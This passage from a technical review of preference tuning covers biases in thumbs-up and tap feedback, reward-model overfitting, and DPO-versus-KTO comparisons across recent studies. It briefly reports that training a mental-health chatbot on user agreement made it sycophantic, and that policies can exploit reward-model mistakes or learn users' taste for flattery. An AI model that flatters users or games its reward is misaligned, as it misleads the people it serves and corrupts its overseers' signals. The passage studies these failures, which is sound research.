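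- The classifier picks up the user's satisfaction with earlier turns and credits it to the latest response.

They therefore used the two classifiers only to help choose responses for supervised fine-tuning. The main reward came from Bradley–Terry models trained on comparisons by paid annotators.

One of those reward models, trained on user traffic, scored the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7 percent of the time, while another, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7 percent. In the live test, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9 percent. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted the reward model, and they now aim for win rates of about 60 percent. The undetermined reward level also caused a problem. They selected prompts with low average rewards, expecting these to be the hard ones, but longer conversations received lower scores, so they got four times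 too many role-play and romantic prompts.

### Silence and the choice to react

A heart requires both a satisfied user and one who bothers to press it:

P(heart) = P(satisfied) × P(press | satisfied)

Even rare hearts would rank responses correctly if every satisfied user were equally likely to press one. They can rank responses incorrectly when satisfied users press more often for some responses than for others. Suppose a factual answer satisfies 90 percent of users, and one in a thousand of those presses the heart. A warm goodbye satisfies only 60 percent, but three in a thousand of those press it. The factual answer then gets hearts from 0.09 percent of users and the goodbye from 0.18 percent, so the classifier wrongly scores the goodbye higher, and more data would only reinforce the error.

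People also differ in how readily they react, so the most active users can dominate the labels. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ToolRec*, tried to correct for this in Xiaobu, an assistant on OPPO phones with more than 150 million monthly users. Below its answers, Xiaobu suggests further requests that the user can tap. After a question about a phone dropped in water, for example, it might offer to clean the speaker. Luo and colleagues counted a set of suggestions as good if the user tapped any of them and as bad otherwise. They had only one set for each conversation, so they trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters using KTO, without a separate reward model.

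They reasoned that a tap means more from someone who rarely taps, and that ignoring the suggestions means more from someone who often does. If c is the user's usual tap rate, the weights are

w = 1 − α tanh( (c − μ)/s ) for a set with a tap

w = 1 + α tanh( (c − μ)/s ) for an ignored set

where tanh is a curve that runs from −1 to 1, α is 0.25 and s reflects how much tap rates vary. μ is 0.07, because three quarters of users have a tap rate no higher than that. For a very frequent tapper, a tap has a weight of about 0.75 and an ignored set about 1.25.

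A second set of weights favours suggestions that trigger a phone function. If the user taps one, its weight is between 1 and 2.25, depending on how popular the function is, and if the user ignores it, its weight is zero. All other suggestions have a weight of 1. The final weight is the larger of the user weight and the function weight for a set with a tap, and the smaller of the two for an ignored set. This cancels the half of the user-weight correction that applies to frequent tappers, because a tap can never have a weight below 1 and an ignored set can never have one above 1. The user weights can only increase the weight of rare tappers' taps and reduce the weight of the sets they ignore.

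Luo and colleagues tested each version on 5 percent of Xiaobu's traffic for a week in April 2026. The table shows tap rates in percent for all users, for users with high past tap rates, and for users with low past tap rates.

| Training | All users | Frequent tappers | Rare tappers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.95 | 83.30 | 9.39 |
| KTO | 31.67 | 84.17 | 9.04 |
| KTO with both kinds of weights | 31.98 | 83.58 | 9.45 |

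Ordinary KTO made the suggestions more attractive to frequent tappers and less attractive to rare ones, as we would expect if frequent tappers supplied most of the good labels. The user weights reversed the loss among rare tappers but reduced the gain among frequent ones. More direct evidence for the weights comes from a separate test, in which adding them alone raised the overall tap rate from 30.51 to 30.90 percent.

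The zero weight is harder to defend as a correction for bias. It removes all evidence that users did not want a particular phone function, which pushes the model towards suggesting such functions. Luo and colleagues intended this because they wanted the assistant to keep offering these functions.

The increase in taps did not come with more relevant suggestions. An AI judge found 97.1 percent of the original model's suggestions relevant, compared with 95.7 percent after training with both kinds of weights. With 1,000 samples per model, this difference could be due to chance, but relevance fell by a similar amount after ordinary KTO and after supervised fine-tuning on the same platform.

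### Strict and lenient users

Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up with probability σ(r − τ), where r is the reward of the response and τ is the user's strictness. A response with a reward of 0 gets a thumbs-up 73 percent of the time from a lenient user (τ = −1) and 27 percent of the time from a strict one (τ = 1). If equal numbers of lenient and strict users ask the same questions, this response gets a thumbs-up 50 percent of the time overall, and a response with a reward of 1 gets a thumbs-up 69 percent of the time, so the thumbs-up rates still rank the two responses correctly.

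If lenient users mostly ask for recipes and strict ones mostly ask for code, the classifier will score recipes above code of the same quality. This shift would do no harm if it depended only on the prompt, but the classifier may base it on how the responses are written. If recipes are chattier than code, it may learn to reward chatty writing in all responses, including answers about code.

When the same user compares two responses to one prompt, τ cancels only because it is the same for both responses. Sun and colleagues' derivation of the Bradley–Terry model lets each annotator's bias also depend on the response, and treats the differences as random noise. But a taste for flattery that most users share is systematic, so the reward model learns it as part of the reward.

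### Faults that paired votes share

The same reasoning separates the faults of single labels from those of user feedback in general.

| Source of error | Effect on a user's vote between two responses |
| --- | --- |
| Strict or lenient user | Cancels |
| Topic that attracts praise or complaints | Cancels |
| Goodwill from earlier turns, or the end of a conversation | Cancels, because both responses follow the same conversation |
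| Silence counted as disapproval | Avoided, because a user who does not vote leaves no label |
| Only some users react | Remains, because voting is also optional |
| Preference for flattery or confident mistakes | Remains |
| Momentary pleasure at odds with later benefit | Remains |
| Policy exploiting the reward model's mistakes | Remains |

Asking for pairs would therefore have helped with much of what Nie and colleagues found in their thumbs-up data, but not with users' preference for being told they are right. Paid annotators reduce the problem of who votes, since the developer chooses them and can give them guidelines, but they still disagree with each other. In one of Nie and colleagues' experiments, three annotators judged each pair. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair agreed with such single judgements 60.2 percent of the time, only slightly above the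 59.0 percent before training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 66.8 to 71.0 percent. The model had learned from the noisy comparisons, but noise in the test labels hid most of the improvement.

### Turning single labels into pairs

A classifier trained on single labels can also supply the pairs that DPO needs. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) does this for Ash, a mental health support chatbot from Slingshot AI. One network predicts 39 things a user may do after a message, such as agreeing, complaining, gaining an insight or returning within a few days. Each prediction is a separate yes-or-no classification, and the reward is a weighted sum of the probabilities. Zhu and colleagues took Ash's lowest-scoring messages, generated alternatives, paired the candidates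 with the highest and lowest rewards, and trained the chatbot on these pairs with DPO and related losses.

Before release, they tested different weights on simulated users. A second model estimated whether each user would return. Its predictions had agreed with live tests on the direction of change in 86 percent of the comparisons where both showed a significant effect.

Rewarding only the predicted chance that a user would return raised predicted retention less than half as much as rewarding the full combination of signals, because single messages hardly changed that prediction. Rewarding only user agreement achieved 95 percent of the full combination's gain, but it made the chatbot sycophantic, a problem that retention alone would not have revealed. Simulated users wrote shorter messages and showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to users disclosing less rather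 than feeling better.

In a live test, the chatbot trained on the combined reward significantly improved long-term retention and increased signs of therapeutic progress. But training on pairs did not reproduce everything the classifier scored highly. In the simulations, user agreement fell in every trained version where it changed, even though it counted positively towards the reward. Users also disengaged more often in every version trained with a reference model.

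No user compared the two responses in any of these pairs, so if the classifier is wrong about which one is better, the preference label is wrong too.

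## Comparisons of DPO and KTO by other research groups

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, and their choices of data, settings and rival methods tend to favour what they propose. Comparisons of DPO and KTO by groups that invented neither are a useful check. The 2024 paper that introduced SimPO used both as baselines, but its models are now old.

### Testing on a new kind of prompt

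A broader comparison dates from January 2026. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with DPO, KTO and several other methods. They took preferences from one domain, the *source*, and tested the models both there and in a different domain, the *target*. There were three tasks:

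- Summaries, with Reddit posts as the source and news articles as the target.
- Helpful answers, with engineering questions as the source and cooking questions as the target.
- Safety, with requests about cybercrime as the source and requests about violence and physical harm as the target.

Karouzos and colleagues trained KTO on the same comparisons as DPO, but split each pair into two separate examples. For the first two tasks, GPT-5-nano compared each output with a human-written one. They also varied the supervised fine-tuning before preference training, using source texts, target texts, a mixture of both, or no fine-tuning.

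Averaged over these four settings, Llama's summaries of Reddit posts beat the human ones 82.6 percent of the time after DPO and 71.5 percent after KTO. On news articles, the win rates were 55.4 and 51.0 percent. DPO's lead shrank from 11.1 points to 4.4 in the new domain for Llama, and from 5.9 to 2.2 for OLMo. But the difference for Llama on news articles ranged from 17 points in DPO's favour to 13 in KTO's, depending on the earlier fine-tuning. On the engineering and cooking questions, the two methods were within 2 points of each other on average.

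KTO did better than DPO on safety. OLMo's safety score, the share of responses that an automatic filter did not flag, fell by an average of 10.0 points between source and target requests after DPO and by 5.1 points after KTO. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that KTO offers the best balance of safety and robustness among the methods that used no synthetic labels. But safety also depended heavily on earlier fine-tuning. Llama's safety score on the target requests after KTO ranged from 35.5 to 70.5 percent.

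DPO also made the outputs more alike than KTO did. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama write 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and measured how much the summaries differed in meaning, where 0 means no difference. After training on source data only, the score was 0.46 with supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 with KTO and 0.24 with DPO. The variety of wording was almost the same for KTO and DPO, at 0.76 and 0.75.

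This may be partly because KTO changed the model less. After fine-tuning on the mixture of domains, Llama had win rates of 61.6 percent on Reddit posts and 57.3 percent on news articles, and a diversity score of 0.31. Adding KTO had almost no effect, leaving the win rates at 60.9 and 55.4 percent and the diversity score at 0.31. Adding DPO raised the win rates to 87.7 and 68.5 percent and reduced the diversity score to 0.21.

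The learning rate is a likely cause. The study used 1e-5 for DPO and 8e-7 for KTO, so DPO's rate was 12.5 times higher, whereas KTO's creators recommend a rate for KTO that is two to ten times higher than DPO's. This cannot explain everything, because KTO at 8e-7 improved Llama considerably when the earlier fine-tuning used only Reddit posts. Even so, the study does not show how well either method can perform at its best.

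The source of the labels mattered more than the choice between the two losses. In another setting, Llama-3.3-70B wrote responses to the target prompts, and Karouzos and colleagues treated these as good and the original human responses as bad. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on news articles reached 78.5 percent with DPO and 83.0 percent with KTO. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries alone reached 83.4 percent, so neither DPO nor KTO improved on it. Diversity fell to 0.07 with all three methods.

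### Code, user conversations and small models

Nechnech and colleagues compared DPO and KTO on code. Their comparison is unusual because its labels apply naturally to single responses, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. The model being trained wrote eight programs for each problem, and they kept at most one that passed and one that failed. KTO could use every program they kept, but DPO needed both a passing and a failing program for the same problem. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, KTO trained on 6,573 programs, which would make at most about 3,300 pairs for DPO.

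This extra data did not clearly help KTO. Across four models and seven benchmarks, KTO scored higher than DPO in 12 cases, lower in 8 and the same in 8. KTO's largest leads were 2.4 points, for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on two versions of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. On the harder LiveCodeBench, the same model scored 11.6 percent with KTO and 11.2 percent with DPO. When Nechnech and colleagues trained the KTO version three times, it averaged 10.9 percent, so that lead was probably due to chance.

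KTO did better in a test of *federated learning*, in which each user's data stay with that user and a central server combines the resulting model updates. Spadea and Seneviratne (2025), in *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained Alpaca-7B on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They tried seven ways of combining the updates and scored each model on three benchmarks. KTO with split pairs beat DPO in all 21 comparisons. These are weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be, because the seven versions share a starting model, a dataset and, on two of the benchmarks, an AI judge. An error that favours KTO in one version could favour it in all of them.

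Spadea and Seneviratne also distributed the split records randomly among the users, so that the good and bad responses to a prompt usually went to different users. KTO still beat DPO in 20 of the 21 comparisons. But the random distribution made the users' data more alike, which can help federated training. The test shows that a single user does not need both responses to a prompt, but it doesn't test prompt mismatch across the whole dataset, which still contained both responses to every prompt.

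DPO did better than KTO in a much smaller test by Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), whose *Proximal Preference Optimization* introduces variants of both methods. They trained GPT-2, GPT-2-medium and Llama-3.2 1B on 400 pairs from each of three datasets, then measured how often the implicit reward was higher for the preferred response in 100 new pairs. DPO was more accurate in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. This measure suits DPO, whose loss directly trains the ranking of pairs, and it is weak evidence of the quality of the text a model writes. Their KTO baseline also differs from the original in computing the reference point from the good responses in the batch instead of from mismatched prompts and responses.

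These differences are also within the range of noise. For GPT-2 on Anthropic-HH, KTO leads 59 percent to 58 in the main results, but DPO leads 56.0 to 52.7 in the paper's separate stability analysis. In that analysis, KTO also moved the model further from the reference model than DPO did, with a KL divergence per token of 2.76 compared with 1.13. So although KTO tended to preserve the original model in the January study, it does not do so in general.

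The table shows KTO's score minus DPO's, so a positive number means KTO scored higher. The January study's figures are averages over the four settings without synthetic labels.

| Study and models | Data | Split pairs for KTO? | Tuning | Metric | KTO minus DPO | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Llama 8B and OLMo 7B | 92,000 comparisons of summaries | Yes | Learning rate 1e-5 for DPO, 8e-7 for KTO | Win rate, percent | Source: −11.1 (Llama), −5.9 (OLMo). Target: −4.4, −2.2 | No error bars |
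| Same study and models | Comparisons of answers to engineering questions | Yes | As above | Win rate, percent | Source: +1.8 (Llama), −1.0 (OLMo). Target: −0.5, −1.2 | No error bars |
| Nechnech and colleagues, four models from 1.5B to 7B | Programs that passed or failed tests | No, some programs have no partner | Learning rate 5e-7 for DPO, 1e-6 for KTO | Average pass rate on seven benchmarks, percent | +0.2 | Standard deviation of KTO's scores up to 0.7 over three runs of one model |
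| Spadea and Seneviratne, Alpaca 7B | Comparisons from Chatbot Arena | Yes | KTO largely kept the set-up of an earlier DPO study | MT-Bench and Vicuna, out of 10 | +0.4 and +0.5 | No error bars |
| Liu and colleagues, three models from 0.1B to 1B | 400 pairs from each of three datasets | Yes | Same β and number of epochs | Pairs ranked correctly, percent | −4.2 | Standard error of roughly 7 points for each of the nine differences |

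The table omits one result in DPO's favour because the paper doesn't give exact scores for it. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B on mathematical reasoning and used DPO for their later experiments because it had "consistently outperformed KTO" in preliminary tests. In the RDRO experiments described earlier, DPO also beat KTO trained on split pairs for three of the four models.

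Overall, DPO performs modestly better when both methods learn from the same comparisons, but the results vary too much to show that either method is better in general. None of these studies trains a model with more than 8 billion parameters or uses labels that people gave to single responses.

### Why split pairs flatter KTO

Because split pairs keep both responses to every prompt, prompt mismatch cannot arise, and the developer doesn't need class weights to correct an imbalance.

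On such data, KTO even starts out in the same direction as DPO. Before training, every log ratio is zero and so is the reference point. With both class weights at 1, KTO raises the log probability of each good response with a weight of β/4 and lowers that of each bad one with the same weight. If ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which the model's parameters must change to increase a quantity fastest, the first KTO step over all 2n records is proportional to

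(β/8) · average over the n pairs of ( ∇ log π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y⁻|x) )

DPO's first step is the same expression with β/2 in place of β/8. KTO's first step therefore has the same direction as DPO's, although KTO's loss does not use the pairing. AdamW, the optimiser in several of these studies, largely removes the fourfold difference in size by rescaling the updates. The two methods diverge later, when KTO gives each response its own weight.

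When labels are collected separately, the two averages can cover different prompts. In the BCO paper's test of prompt mismatch, this led KTO to make a model worse at one of its tasks.

Splitting pairs can also work against KTO, because the preferred response in a pair is not necessarily good. Lee and colleagues paired responses from a 7-billion-parameter model with worse ones from a 3-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning Nemotron-8B on the better responses alone reduced its scores in mathematics, but DPO on the pairs improved them. Splitting these pairs would label the 7-billion-parameter model's responses good, even though imitating them lowered the scores. This may be one reason DPO did better than KTO in their tests, which included pairs of this kind.

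### Three ways to equalise the data

A fair comparison has to hold something constant, and there are at least three reasonable choices.

When DPO and KTO train on *the same responses*, n comparisons for DPO become 2n labels for KTO. This is the best way to isolate the effect of the loss, but it doesn't show how useful 2n separately collected labels would be, because one label in a split pair determines the other.

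With the same number of judgements, DPO trains on n comparisons and KTO on n labels, so KTO trains on half as many responses. This setup shows how much a model learns from one human decision, but it ignores the extra time a comparison takes.

In a comparison at *the same annotation cost*, each method gets as much data as a fixed budget can buy. This is the most useful comparison for a developer who has not collected data yet. Its result depends on local prices and on whether the responses already exist.

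Whether DPO or KTO scores higher can depend on whether they are compared on the same data or the same budget. In an example with invented numbers, DPO reaches a win rate of 60 percent with 10,000 comparisons, which cost $1 each. KTO reaches 56 percent with 10,000 labels and gains 3 points each time the number of labels doubles, whether the labels come from split pairs or from separate judgements. Splitting the 10,000 comparisons gives KTO 20,000 labels and a win rate of 59 percent, just below DPO. If the same $10,000 is spent on separate labels at 25 cents each, KTO gets 40,000 labels and reaches 62 percent, which is above DPO.

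| What is held constant | Data for DPO | Data for KTO | DPO's win rate | KTO's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judgements | 10,000 comparisons | 10,000 labels | 60 | 56 |
| Responses | 10,000 comparisons | 20,000 labels | 60 | 59 |
| Annotation cost of $10,000 | 10,000 comparisons | 40,000 labels | 60 | 62 |

DPO wins by 4 points under the first rule and by 1 point under the second, and KTO wins by 2 points under the third, which makes the costs equal. KTO needs about 25,200 labels to reach 60 percent, so the methods tie when a label costs about 40 cents. If labels cost more, DPO wins under all three rules.

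The studies that split pairs use the same responses for both methods. The code experiment comes closer to comparing the methods at equal cost, because both used the same generated programs and automatic tests. None of these studies measures the cost of human annotation, although cost is a common reason for choosing KTO. *Expanding Foundational Language Capabilities in Open-Source LLMs through a Korean Case Study* (2025), for example, explains that its developers chose KTO because pairs in Korean are hard to collect and they expected it to perform about as well as DPO.

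More data may also make little difference once a dataset is large enough, in which case it hardly matters how the budgets are equalised. When Karouzos and colleagues used only a tenth of their synthetic labels, Llama's win rate on news articles fell from 78.5 to 77.1 percent with DPO and rose from 83.0 to 84.4 percent with KTO.

### Settings, judges and response length

Giving both methods the same learning rate may be unfair, since each may need a different one. It is better to tune both with the same effort, but that can mean trying the same number of values for each setting or using the same number of runs for each method. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three settings for KTO: β and the two class weights. Standard DPO has only β. Trying three values of each setting in every combination takes 3 runs for DPO and 27 for KTO. With an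 equal number of runs, KTO's settings get a much less thorough search.

These settings can matter more than the choice of method. Nechnech and colleagues tested the class weights in their extended version of KTO on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Raising the weight on failed programs from 1 to 2.5 reduced the LiveCodeBench score from 12.7 to 4.9 percent, a far larger change than any difference between KTO and DPO in the same paper. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) compares the methods on safety in Singlish, the English spoken in Singapore, and reports unstable rewards and gradients when training with KTO. It suggests that this happens because the reference point pushes the loss into the flat part of its curve.

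Poor tuning can also make a method look worse than it is. In Afanasyev and Iov's experiments, SimPO reduced Gemma3-4B's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 7.6 to 0.7. They attribute the drop to SimPO's loss function, but they used the same learning rate for SimPO as for DPO, so unsuitable settings could also be responsible.

The judge adds another source of error. In a check of the January study's question-answering results, GPT-5-nano agreed with individual human annotators 62 to 80 percent of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The judge and the annotators could still share a preference for a certain style. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the forum, such as an engineer's answer to a cooking question, models trained only on source data lost 3 to 4 points, more than the average difference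 between DPO and KTO on those questions. Automatic tests of code avoid this problem, but they measure only whether a program works.

Response length can influence a judge too. In the original KTO experiments, DPO without earlier fine-tuning made responses much longer, so a judge could favour DPO for its detail or KTO for rambling less. Limiting length creates a different bias. Karouzos and colleagues stopped answers to the engineering and cooking questions after 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, which could cut off the end of a longer answer. Adjusting win rates for length helps correct for a judge's preference for longer or shorter answers, but not for the missing text.

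The result of a comparison between DPO and KTO may also depend on how similar the two responses in each pair are, even with the same models, budget and judge. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) describes a failure of DPO on pairs of software tool commands, where the two commands often differ only in the value of one parameter. Everything before that value has the same probability in both responses and cancels out of DPO's loss, so the model learns only from the value and whatever follows it. Pairs of very different responses give DPO much more text to learn from.
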